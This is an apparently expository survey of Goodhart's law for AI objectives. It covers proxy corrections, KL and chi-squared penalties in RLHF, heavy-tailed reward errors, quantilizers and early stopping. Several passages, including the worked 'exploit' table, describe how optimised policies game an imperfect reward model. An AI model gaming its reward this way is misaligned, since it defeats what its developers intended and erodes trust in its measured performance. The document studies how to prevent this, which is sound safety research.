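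Whether this works depends on which generalisation the system finds. The vase example is favourable because the rule the designer wants, "don't break vases", is simpler than a list of colours. One commenter pointed out that the simplest rule can also be the wrong one. If people reward a system by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be the simplest rule that fits all the evidence.

The Arbital article gives a related reason for pessimism. Although "poisonous" is a single word, the set of poisonous molecules has an extremely complicated boundary, and the boundary of "bad for people" is likely to be at least as complicated. A few labelled examples are unlikely to determine such a boundary in every direction a system might explore. In a comment on the article, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that maximising an explicit objective with a special penalty for bad solutions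 "looks totally doomed". He concluded that designers should avoid building systems that maximise explicit objectives, and expected most reasonable people to agree.

### Searching for mistakes in the correction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, raised a more general objection that applies even to a correction with a sound statistical basis. A system that maximises V tends to find options where V is too high. If it maximises V + W′ instead, the correction becomes part of what it optimises, so it will tend to find options where V + W′ is too high, including those where the designer made the deduction too small.

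Suppose we extend the A and B example to 100 options, with the same prior. The designer assumes a typical error of 1 for all of them. This is right for 99 options, but the typical error for the last one is actually 10. The system will pick that option almost 30% of the time. When it does, the option's true value will average about 5.5, while the best-looking of the other options would have been worth about 9.5.

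If the designer makes the opposite mistake and assumes too large an error for one option, the system will usually pick another that is almost as good. Mistakes in the two directions may be equally common, but the system tends to pick the options where the mistake is harmful. So W′ has to be accurate for the options that look best after the correction, not just on average, and these are the options where the designer is most likely to have made a mistake.

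Demski and Garrabrant raise a similar question in *Robust Delegation*. They ask whether a prior that describes ordinary proposals well can also anticipate the faults of proposals that a system has optimised to look good to that prior. They doubt that even human judgement would be reliable under these conditions, so an AI with a perfect copy of it would have the same problem. Yudkowsky extends the argument to a system that treats V as an estimate of a further target, since people could also make mistakes in defining that target.

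Corrections can still be useful despite this objection. In the example with 100 options, the system still picks a good option about 70% of the time, and a designer who had identified the one unreliable score could have removed the problem entirely. But how accurate a correction needs to be depends on how many chances the system has to find a mistake in it.

### Is a mixture of imperfect goals any safer?

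Armstrong's thousand-variable model spreads the system's belief over many possible goals and maximises their weighted average. Demski objected in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that if every candidate goal is somewhat wrong, the average is too. It may be closer to the intended goal U than any single candidate and so withstand more optimisation, but Demski saw no reason to expect it to withstand an unlimited amount.

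Demski had earlier believed that Bayesian reasoning at least avoids regressional Goodhart, the kind caused by noise, but withdrew that claim in the post. The proof that outcomes don't fall short of Bayesian estimates on average assumes the prior is correct. Theorists often replace this with a weaker assumption, realizability, which requires only that the truth be among the hypotheses the system considers. Demski thought even this was unrealistic, because the system is a small part of a world more complicated than any set of hypotheses it can hold.

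The A and B example shows what happens when realizability fails. Suppose the system chooses between such options many times, and each time B turns out to be worth about 7.8 instead of 12.2. If all of the system's hypotheses put B's error at 1, it may revise its other beliefs, but it can't learn that the error is 3, however many results it sees.

Demski therefore proposed calibration as a better standard. A calibrated system's estimates leave no pattern that someone could use to improve them, so options that it values at 12 are worth 12 on average. If its estimates for options like B had been too high, a system that learned from its record would lower them, even without an explanation for the error. This requires many observations of how such options turn out, so calibration helps little with extreme options that the system has rarely or never tried.

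Demski's other main argument holds even if the true goal is among the candidates. A goal's weight in the mixture determines how the system trades it off against the others, but doesn't guarantee it any share of the outcome. Suppose there are ten candidate goals, each with a weight of 10% and a score between 0 and 1. The system will let the true goal's score fall from 1 to 0 if this raises each of the other nine scores by more than 1/9.

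In the worst case, the true goal is safe only if its weight is more than half. Let the weight be p, and suppose that some outcome gives the true goal its full score of 1. That outcome is worth at least p to the system, so the system won't choose anything worth less. An outcome that scores u on the true goal is worth at most pu + (1 − p), even if it fully satisfies every other goal. The system can therefore choose it only if

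pu + (1 − p) ≥ p, which means that u ≥ (2p − 1) / p.

If p is 0.9, the true goal is guaranteed at least 0.89 of its maximum. At 0.6 the guarantee falls to a third, and at 0.5 or below it disappears. Demski considered this worst case too pessimistic, because goals with substantial weight probably resemble the true one in many ways, and it's hard to satisfy all the others while completely neglecting a goal they largely overlap with. But nobody had worked out how much overlap would be enough.

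Armstrong replied that the half-weight result holds only if the true goal is roughly linear in resources, so that each unit adds as much as the last. Many human goals aren't linear, and the value achieved may drop steeply if some key variable falls too low. A system that accounts for this will tend to keep any such variable from collapsing.

For example, suppose a system must divide a fixed stock of resources between two goals, with weights of 90% and 10%. If each goal's score is linear in the resources it receives, the system gives everything to the first goal. If each score is instead the logarithm of those resources, the system divides the stock in proportion to the weights, and the second goal gets 10%. The second goal gets a share, despite being less likely, because its score would fall without limit as its resources approached zero.

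Armstrong agreed that realizability is necessary. He hoped to secure it by defining human preferences as the output of a particular construction process, so that the right answer would be among the candidates by definition. Demski replied that this might change his view, but he thought it safer to design for the case where no candidate is right, partly because people may not have an exact utility function. Demski also accepted that protecting the true goal required some further assumption, though he preferred one about how much the candidates agree to one about resources. Armstrong summarized that both thought extra information could reduce the problem, and that it was unclear whether such information could solve it.

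In a handwritten correction, the designer has to supply the information about steep losses. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong examined which mistakes a designer could safely make. He sorted variables into those valuable in proportion to their amount, those necessary for anything to have value, such as the existence of conscious minds, and those that are disastrous if they become negative, such as suffering.

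A mistake about how many variables are necessary does limited damage. If there are 100 candidates and the designer thinks ten are truly necessary, letting one candidate fail lowers the system's expected value by 10%. If the designer thinks 20 are, the loss is 20%. Either way, the system has a strong reason to preserve all 100. A mistake about the kind of variable is much worse. If the designer lists conscious minds as valuable but not necessary, the system may trade all of them away for enough of something else.

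Armstrong argued against maximising the minimum over all the candidate goals instead of their average. Using the minimum seems more cautious, but he objected that it ignores how much each goal gains or loses. If one necessity has already failed, the system would sacrifice almost all of another valuable thing for a tiny chance of restoring the first. In his view, any good argument for caution is also information about the goal, so the designer can include it in the average and still allow sensible trade-offs.

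A commenter replied that this reasoning fails when an opponent chooses the unknown facts. Suppose a vehicle has to cross a field where an enemy has laid a limited number of mines, and every route crosses some spots that could be mined. The enemy places the mines where they will do the most damage, so if the driver can't predict the enemy's choices, no fixed set of probabilities describes them. The driver then has to plan for the worst arrangement and probably choose the route at random.

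## What do the correction terms used in training guarantee?

Companies that train language models already add handwritten terms to imperfect objectives. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to give answers that score highly on a reward model, which is learned from people's judgements. The reward model is the proxy V. The added term penalizes the language model for moving away from a reference policy π₀, usually the same model before this stage of training. It doesn't estimate the gap between V and the intended goal, because nobody knows V's error on every possible answer. Developers hope that V is fairly accurate for the answers π₀ tends to give, because people judged answers like those.

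### The KL penalty

The usual objective is

E[V | π] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(x) log(π(x) / π₀(x)).

The sum runs over all possible answers x, and π(x) is the probability that the policy gives answer x. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as π concentrates on answers that π₀ rarely gives. It is measured in nats. A policy that gives only the best 1% of the reference policy's answers has a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats. The designer chooses β, the penalty per nat. According to *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026), most practical implementations use this KL penalty.

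For a single answer, the correction term is W′(x) = −β log(π(x) / π₀(x)). It depends on how much likelier the answer is under the new policy than under the reference policy, not on whether V scores it accurately. An original proof and a string of nonsense that the reward model scores too highly receive the same correction if they were equally unlikely under the reference policy and are equally likely under the new one.

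The policy that maximises this objective has an exact formula:

π(x) = π₀(x) exp(V(x) / β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model can give a plain answer, with V and U both 0, a good answer, with V and U both 2, or an exploit that scores 8 on V but is worth −5. The reference policy almost never gives the exploit.

| Policy | Plain answer | Good answer | Exploit | Average V | Average U |
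|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| β = 4 | 84.1% | 15.2% | 0.7% | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| β = 2 | 73.5% | 22.0% | 4.5% | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| β = 1 | 19.5% | 15.9% | 64.6% | 5.49 | −2.91 |

A high β prevents most of the possible improvement, and a low β leads mostly to the exploit. The shift between them is abrupt because β sits inside an exponential. V keeps rising as β falls, so a designer who watched only V would keep lowering β.

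*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a similar small example. As the penalty weakens, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then falls to 0.40. With a second proxy, which favours a bad answer close to the reference policy's usual behaviour, the true reward falls as soon as the penalty weakens. No value of β helps here, because the penalty depends on V being reliable near the reference policy.

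*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the gain in the reward being maximised is exactly β times the sum of the KL divergences between the trained policy and the reference model, measured in each direction. Developers can estimate this gain from the reference model alone, before any training. But if that reward is the proxy V, they can't use the result to predict what happens to the intended goal U. The paper also finds that the outcome moves further from the ideal as the reward error grows and the penalty shrinks.

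### When rare errors are enormous

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty can fail completely when the proxy scores of the reference policy's answers have a heavy tail and a finite average. For any target score, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy beats the target within the budget. The proof also assumes that each action has a predictable effect and that the score depends only on the final state. Language models meet both conditions because each step adds a word or part of a word, and the reward model scores the finished text.

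Suppose the probability that a reference answer scores above t is 1/t³, for any t of at least 1. The average score is then 1.5. Now suppose a policy copies the reference policy, except that it gives answers scoring above a million once in 100,000 times instead of once in 10¹⁸. Its average score is 15 higher, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.0003 nats. If it instead gives answers scoring above a billion once in a million times, its average score is 1,500 higher, and the divergence is only about 0.00005 nats. A policy can therefore achieve the same increase in average score with less divergence by using more extreme answers.

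This doesn't work with an exponential tail, where the probability of a score above t is e⁻ᵗ. Extreme answers are then so rare that raising the average score by 10 in this way requires roughly 10 nats, no matter how extreme the answers are.

The policy behaves like the reference policy in all but a tiny fraction of cases, so the average of U stays near its baseline unless U also has a heavy tail. If the heavy tail comes entirely from errors in the reward model, V can grow without limit while U ends up no higher than its baseline.

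The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues thought that with a fixed β, V and the KL divergence would probably grow together, so U could grow too. They were more worried about designers who cap the KL divergence or keep adjusting β to hold it near a target. Under a cap, making the rare exploits more extreme greatly raises V, and the system can stay under the cap by giving up some quality in its ordinary answers.

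They also proved that U grows without limit as β approaches zero if U and the error are independent, both have light tails, and U has no upper limit. Light tails are not enough without independence. Suppose U follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and V is exact except when U lies between −1 and 1, where it has an error with a standard deviation of 2. Very high values of V then come almost entirely from that range, so selecting for ever higher V never raises the average of U much above 1.

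To see which case applies in practice, the paper examines two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Both models scored 30,000 random strings, and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores mostly looked like a bell curve, though the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. The paper also uses an optimisation method to search for strings with extreme scores. A policy that gave the best string found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward, while its KL divergence from the original policy would rise by about 13 nats. With the same divergence, it could instead give only the best one in 600,000 of its usual answers.

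So these reward models probably don't have the heavy tails that the theorem requires. The evidence is indirect, because the experiments measured the tail of V, not of the error, and the search could cover only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. The paper also says that the errors of real reward models probably depend on U, in which case light tails guarantee little. It concludes that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked.

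A designer can remove a heavy tail by capping the reward, but this creates a new gap between the proxy and the goal when the large values are real. A stock-trading system with capped rewards, for example, has no incentive to avoid a huge loss. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) instead changes the penalty to Rényi divergence, a relative of KL that puts more weight on large increases in an answer's probability. For any fixed budget, this limits how far the proxy can rise, provided the tail falls at least as fast as exp(−xᵏ) for some positive k. That condition allows some heavy tails but excludes those that fall more slowly, such as 1/t³.

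### Chi-squared penalties

The chi-squared divergence, χ²(π ‖ π₀), is the average of π(x)/π₀(x) − 1 over the new policy's answers. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it changes little if an answer becomes a billion times likelier instead of a million times. The policy that gained 15 points with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million.

Laidlaw and colleagues derived a guarantee for U from this measure. Let r be the correlation between V and U under the reference policy, and let σ be the standard deviation of each reward under that policy. If ΔU and ΔV are the new policy's improvements over the reference policy, then

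ΔU / σ\_U ≥ (1/r) × [ΔV / σ\_V − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

Measured in standard deviations, V equals r times U plus a remainder. Under the reference policy, this remainder is uncorrelated with U and has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Moving to a new policy can change the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²) χ²), so any rise in V beyond that must come from U.

Suppose r is 0.8 and training raises V by two standard deviations. If χ² is 4, U must have risen by at least one standard deviation. If χ² is 16, the lower bound is −0.5 standard deviations, so U may have fallen. The guarantee also requires that the new policy never do anything the reference policy has no chance of doing, since the chi-squared divergence would then be infinite.

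The resulting objective is V minus λ√χ², with λ = σ\_V √(1 − r²). The designer has to supply the correlation r, and a weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty. The guarantee is that the system will do no worse than the reference policy, a condition it can always meet by not changing at all. Laidlaw and colleagues showed that guaranteeing an improvement is hard in general.

Laidlaw and colleagues also change what the penalty measures. A KL penalty in RLHF compares the actions two policies would take in the same situation, while theirs compares occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy reaches each situation and what it does there. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, where the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step differs little from the reference policy in each action, but over time it takes the patient's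 glucose far outside the healthy range. They proved that penalties on actions alone can't, in general, provide a lower bound on U.

They tested the penalties in five settings. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better.

| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
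| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every penalty in the table prevented the collapse that came from maximising V alone, though KL still led to a slight loss in the glucose simulator. In that simulator, the chi-squared penalty captured about 86% of the improvement from training on U, but in the pandemic simulator it captured only about 11%. For the language model, the two kinds of comparison are equivalent because each answer is a single decision, and the chi-squared penalty had only a small advantage. The "true" reward there was a larger reward model, not people's judgements.

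These figures are for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. A designer who can't measure U would have to choose the strength from an estimate of r, and might do worse. Chi-squared penalties, however, performed well over a wider range of strengths. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* builds on the same definition of a correlated proxy, so it also starts from an assumed r.

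Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, reached a similar conclusion while studying how well a system can do if it learns from a fixed set of human comparisons and can't request more. With rewards between 0 and R, a KL penalty lets an answer's probability grow by a factor of up to about exp(R/β), whereas their chi-squared penalty limits the factor to about 1 + R/β. In the three-answer example, a simple chi-squared penalty with β = 1 makes the exploit about nine times more likely, while KL makes it 646 times more likely. The average of U rises to 0.51 with the chi-squared penalty, while no choice of β gets the KL policy above 0.29. The example favours chi-squared because the exploit starts out so rare.

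Huang and colleagues illustrated the advantage with an example of four possible answers. The first is a safe answer worth 0.5, which the reference policy gives half the time. The second and third are rare, and one is worth 1 while the other is worth 0. The fourth is common and worth 0. If the reference policy gives each rare answer once in 200 times, a dataset of 100 pairs of answers will contain neither about 13% of the time. The data then can't show which rare answer is the good one, so the learned reward model may favor the wrong one.

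Suppose it does, and β is 0.1. The KL policy gives the worthless rare answer about 60% of the time, and the average of U is 0.20, well below the safe answer's 0.5. The paper's method, which combines the two penalties, gives the worthless answer only 3% of the time and averages about 0.47. A larger β would make the KL policy safer, but it would also make the policy give the worthless common answer more often. In an extended version of the example, no value of β fixes the KL policy.

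The theorem bounds how far the system falls short of any other policy. With n comparisons and a well-chosen β, the bound is proportional to √(C/n), where C is one plus the other policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. C is 2 for always giving the safe answer and 200 for always giving the good rare one. The system can therefore learn to match the safe answer from modest data, but it needs 100 times as much to match the rare one with the same accuracy, and it loses any improvement that the data don't cover.

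The theorem also assumes realizability and a limited range of rewards. The ideal β depends on C, which the designer doesn't know, and according to the paper it is unclear how to choose β from data. A default β still gives a guarantee proportional to C/√n, but when C is 200 this is about 14 times weaker than the guarantee with the ideal β.

### Choosing at random from the best options

A quantilizer limits optimisation without adding a penalty. Jessica Taylor proposed the method while she was a researcher at MIRI, which announced it in *New paper* (2015). The designer supplies a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions people would take, weighted by how often they would take them. The system ranks these actions by V, keeps the top fraction f, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to its original probability.

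Suppose V's average error over the trusted distribution is at most c. In the worst case, all of that error is overestimation in the top fraction f, so the expected overestimation is at most c/f. If c is 0.02 and f is 0.01, the limit is 2, which guarantees nothing if V runs from 0 to 1. Raising f to 0.1 lowers the limit to 0.2. Setting f to 1 lowers it to 0.02, but the system then just imitates the trusted distribution. A designer who will accept an expected overestimation of r can set f = c/r.

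The same reasoning covers harms that V leaves out. A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/f times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution, so with f = 0.1 its expected harm is at most ten times that of the trusted distribution. Taylor showed that quantilization is optimal among strategies with this limit. The limit would also rule out the policy that exploited the heavy tail, which made some answers 10 trillion times more likely.

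However, a quantilizer can't search far beyond what the trusted distribution already contains. If the scores follow a bell curve, a quantilizer with f = 0.01 gets an average score about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a million samples would score about 4.9. The quantilizer's score may be enough for ordinary work, but a plan that nobody would think of stays nearly as unlikely as it was under the trusted distribution.

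El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough guide to how small f can safely be when U is bounded and the error is independent of U but has a power-law tail, like the 1/t³ tail above. Selecting a fraction smaller than about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between V and U, can then reduce U. With a correlation of 0.9, this means selecting at least about the top half. With 0.99 it means at least the top 14%, and selecting only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors follow a bell curve, much stricter selection is safe.

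Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. If a system quantilizes ten separate decisions with f = 0.1, a particular sequence of ten actions can become 10 billion times more likely. MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

It's also unclear where a trusted distribution would come from or how anyone would estimate c. In their essay for MIRI, Demski and Garrabrant describe the acceptable risk as a knob that seems to improve performance as the designer turns it up, until the system fails, possibly without warning. They also doubt that a quantilizer would keep its method when it modifies itself, a problem for a later section.

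*when to use quantilization* gives one reason to expect a small c when the trusted distribution comes from a human teacher. Teachers may forget to penalise some failures, but they are less likely to forget mistakes they often make themselves. Costs missing from V should therefore be rare in the teacher's behaviour. This seems reasonable for accidents that a teacher would notice, but less so for harms that people routinely cause without noticing.

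### Stopping before the proxy turns harmful

Training usually improves V step by step, so a designer could also stop it early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows when to stop if the designer knows only a limit on how much V and U disagree.

A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation. A reward function is then a direction in this space, and a policy's expected reward depends on how far it lies in that direction. The angle between the directions of the proxy V and the intended goal U measures how much they disagree. At first, training can move the policy straight in the direction of V, and U also rises if the angle is below 90 degrees. Eventually the policy reaches the boundary of the set of possible policies and has to turn. Each turn takes it further from the direction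 of V, so V rises more slowly, and U may start to fall.

The designer supplies θ, an upper limit on the angle between V and U. If training moves at an angle φ to V, some possible U within θ of V will fall once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees. The designer can detect this from V alone, because V's gain per unit of distance is proportional to cos φ. Training stops when this gain drops below sin θ times its maximum. If θ is 30 degrees, training stops when V rises at less than half its maximum rate, and if θ is zero, it never needs to stop.

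As long as V's rate of gain only falls during training, this rule picks the stopping point with the best worst-case result. In tests on small simulated environments, such as grids and randomly generated decision problems, U rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule and in none with it. However, the system lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average when using the rule, depending on the type and size of the environment. The losses were smaller when V and U were close.

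That's a lot to give up when about four in five runs would have been fine without the rule. The rule stops training as soon as any possible U would start to fall, even if almost all the others would have kept rising. The paper recommends the method mainly when avoiding a fall in U is essential.

The guarantee also depends entirely on θ. If the designer sets it too high, training stops earlier than necessary. If the true angle is larger than θ, the result can be as bad as without early stopping. The paper suggests estimating θ from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from expert judgements of U. Calculating a policy's coordinates also takes a lot of computation in large environments.

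### Could a Bayesian mixture do the same work?

Armstrong wanted designers to put any good reason for caution into a weighted average of possible goals. *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* considers the objection that a cautious method might come with a theorem that limits its losses. Armstrong argued that designers who knew such a theorem could use it to build a better average, which would also account for the downsides of caution. This is appealing in the case of early stopping, where a designer who knew that a harmful U was very unlikely could keep training and collect the reward that the stopping rule gives up.

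But a limit on the error doesn't determine how likely each pattern of error is. Suppose a designer knows only that c is 0.02. V might overestimate every action by 0.02, a random 1% of actions by 2, or the top-scoring 1% by 2, with no error on the remaining actions in the last two cases. A quantilizer with f = 0.01 has an expected overestimation of 0.02 in the first two cases and 2 in the third. If the third case has a probability of 1%, the overall expectation is about 0.04, and at 50% it is about 1. The designer needs that probability to compute a Bayesian average and can't get it from c. The limit of c/f = 2 holds whatever the probability is.

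*When to use quantilization* notes that the quantilizer theorems give the best lower bound on the true value when any cost at all might be missing from V. An average could do better if its probabilities were right, but a designer who had to invent them would again face the problem of a mistaken prior. A wrong c would be just as damaging to a quantilizer, but c is a single number, and the designer can check it against samples from the trusted distribution if someone can judge U for those samples.

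Armstrong described his argument as not fully proven. He allowed that, in practice, a cruder and more cautious rule might be safer, because people may be too clever when they try to write down all their trade-offs. He would have liked an AI to correct for this bias too, but suspected that programming it to do so might also be too clever.

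## How does the gap change as the system becomes more capable?

Isnasene warned that a designer might need to make W′ a function of the system's capability. Whether that is necessary depends on what the designer knows about the error in V. A more capable system usually chooses an option with a larger gap, but the right correction for any given option can stay the same.

### A growing gap with an unchanging correction

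Suppose the true values of a system's options follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and V adds an independent error with the same distribution. The system compares n options and picks the one with the highest V.

| Options compared | Average V of the choice | Average U of the choice | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
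| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The overestimate roughly doubles between the first row and the last. But U and the error have equal variances, so the shrinkage formula gives k = ½, and the best estimate of U is half the score in every row. An option that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, regardless of how many options it was chosen from.

If a designer measured the overestimate at n = 10 and always deducted 1.09, the corrected score with 1,000 options would average 3.49, which is 1.20 too high. Because all the options are equally noisy, this error would affect the forecast but not which option is chosen. More search also keeps improving U, so a growing gap is not evidence of harm.

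Armstrong's correction, which assumes the strong form of Goodhart's law, does depend on capability. It uses C, the extra V that a system gets by maximising V instead of following the default. C grows with the system's power, so the most powerful systems can rule out the most candidate gaps, but a larger C doesn't make the assumption more likely to be true. If the default here is to pick an option at random, C rises from 2.18 to 4.58 as n goes from 10 to 1,000. At n = 1,000, a system that assumed the strong form would conclude that maximising V makes the gap worse by at least 4.58, but the true figure is 2.29. It would therefore wrongly rank the random option at least as high as its best one.

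### Errors that appear only at high scores

Now suppose one option in a hundred has a typical error of 3 instead of 1, and nobody can tell which ones.

| Score V | Chance that the option is a noisy one | Expected U | Half the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 0.99 | 1 |
| 4 | 10% | 1.84 | 2 |
| 6 | 86% | 0.94 | 3 |
| 8 | 99.9% | 0.80 | 4 |

Halving the score works well for scores up to about 4, and a system that compares ten options rarely finds one that scores higher. A system that compares 100,000 options will almost always pick one with a noisy score of about 10 and a true value of about 1, which is no better than what the weaker system usually picks.

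A designer who knew about the noisy options could write down the whole curve in advance, and it would stay correct for systems of any strength. But one who estimated the correction from a weak system's results would have almost no data about the scores where halving fails. In practice, corrections need to change with capability because a stronger system reaches options for which the designer's model of the error is wrong.

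The shape of the error distribution can have the same effect even when it is the same for every option. El-Mhamdi and Hoang compared distributions in which extreme errors are more or less common. The next table shows the expected U of an option when U is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the typical error is about 0.1. With the power-law error, the probability of an error above t falls as 1/t³.

| Score V | Bell-curve error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
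|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 1.5 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

With a bell-curve error, a higher score always means a higher expected U. With an exponential error, scores above 1 carry no further information about U, so extra optimisation is useless but harmless. With a power-law error, an extreme score mostly reflects an extreme error, and expected U falls back toward its average of 0.5, so the system should prefer an option that scores 1.1 to one that scores 10. A designer who had seen only scores near 1.1 could hardly tell the three cases apart.

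El-Mhamdi and Hoang also constructed a case in which stricter selection on V drives U toward minus infinity. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of U, but its tail is thickest where U is very low, so the highest values of V come from the worst options. They suspect that heavy tails are common when an algorithm changes its own environment, as a recommendation system does when its suggestions alter what users want.

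### What a stronger system can trade away

A stronger system may also gain control over things that a weaker one couldn't affect. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a world that has several valuable attributes and limited resources, and a proxy that counts only some of those attributes.

The paper's example is a content recommender. The intended goal, U, is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The proxy, V, counts only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose these two start at 2 each, the other two start at 6, and none can fall below zero. U is then 16. The system can raise revenue and engagement quality to about 3.7 each without lowering the other two, which brings U to 19.5. After that, it can raise V further only by reducing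 diversity and well-being. These trade-offs increase U at first, to a peak of 20 when all four attributes equal 5. By the time V reaches its maximum, diversity and well-being are at zero and U is 14.1. The gap between U and V stays at 12 until the trade-offs begin, then shrinks to zero as diversity and well-being are lost, so a designer watching the size of the gap would see it improve.

Their main theorem is that maximising an incomplete proxy eventually pushes U below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough and a condition called compactness holds. Compactness roughly means that nobody can push an attribute toward plus or minus infinity while staying within the resource limit and keeping U above a fixed level. If compactness fails, the result does not hold for at least one incomplete proxy.

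Neth argues that compactness is too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the harm depends on how far the omitted attribute can fall. In the example of happiness and beauty, compactness holds, but a system that starts with 2 units of each still ends up slightly better off, because beauty can't go below zero. It is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a minimum. If we squeeze the sum of happiness and beauty into the range from 0 to 1 without changing how it ranks outcomes, the maximiser of V makes the same mistake, but compactness no longer holds.

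Neth replaces compactness with conditions that don't depend on the scale of U. "Minimal balance" holds when the best feasible outcome leaves at least one omitted feature above its minimum, which guarantees that a maximiser of V misses that outcome. The strong form of Goodhart's law relies on "actual balance", the condition that some omitted feature is too important to lose. These conditions explain more convincingly why proxies fail, but without further assumptions about the path the system takes, they can't be used to estimate how capable a system must be before U starts to fall.

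Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that designers can avoid the problem by repeatedly changing the proxy. At each stage, the designers find the attributes for which a unit of resources currently affects U the most and the least, and the system trades one against the other while holding the rest fixed. U then converges to its best feasible value. But Neth points out that the designers need to measure each attribute and its effect on U, and people use proxies because they can't do this.

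### Gaming that responds to the correction

The errors described so far don't depend on what the designer does about them. But when someone games the measure, how much they game it depends on how the measure works, including any correction. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, studied a statistician who fits a prediction rule to honest data and then applies it to people who can manipulate their data at a known cost.

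Suppose a lender gives applicants 2 points for each unit of savings they report. An applicant gains 1 from each point and loses m² by overstating savings by m units. The net gain from overstating, 2m − m², is highest at m = 1, so every score is 2 points too high. If the lender raises the weight to 3 points per unit, applicants overstate their savings by 1.5 units and scores are 4.5 points too high. Neither error appears in data from applicants who report their savings honestly.

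Hennessy and Goodhart therefore evaluate each candidate rule on the data as people would manipulate them under that rule, and choose the rule that predicts best. If the cost of manipulation depends on the absolute amount, as it does here, the best rule lowers every score by a constant. If the cost depends on the percentage, the best rule gives the manipulated variables less weight.

The method works because the statistician knows the cost of manipulation. If new software halved this cost for the lender's applicants, they would overstate their savings by 2 units under the original rule, and the necessary deduction would double from 2 to 4. An AI system can probably game its objective more easily as it becomes more capable, and its designers don't know how difficult each manipulation is for it. They would have to predict how a more capable system would exploit V + W′ before choosing W′.

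### How much would a safe objective have to specify?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider the extreme case of a system that knows its environment and fully maximises a V that designers fixed in advance. A robot that acts without any information, such as one controlled by an untrained neural network, will probably fall over, while an extremely capable robot that maximises an arbitrary goal may rearrange the whole world to suit it. They assume the second result is far worse, and call an outcome catastrophic if its expected value is below a threshold t between the values of these two results.

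They proved that avoiding catastrophe requires

I(U; V) ≥ (1/a) × D(t ‖ s),

where I(U; V) is the number of bits of information that V contains about U. The number a measures how attainable outcomes are. It is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable system could bring about any one outcome that it aimed for. D(t ‖ s) is the KL divergence between two weighted coins that land heads with probabilities t and s, and s is the average value of maximising an arbitrary goal plus half its standard deviation.

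The factor 1/a appears because most outcomes are unattainable, so V has to identify many safe ones. A system that works down the list will try about 1/a outcomes before it finds one it can reach. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for a coding agent that runs a company's software, describing a single outcome could take terabytes, and V might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

Nobody has measured the numbers that determine whether the bound is prohibitive. If t is 0.5 and s is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. Even if a is one in a billion, the bound is only about 290 megabytes, which a company could collect. For the bound to reach terabytes for each outcome, s has to be extremely close to zero.

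The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one outcome is good tells you nothing about the others. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by dividing outcomes into groups whose members all have the same value. The bound keeps its form, but a becomes the probability of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that similar outcomes are about equally attainable, so grouping them would hardly lower the bound. That seems right for narrow groups. But if a capable system could almost always reach some broad group, a would be close to 1 and the bound would shrink to a few bits.

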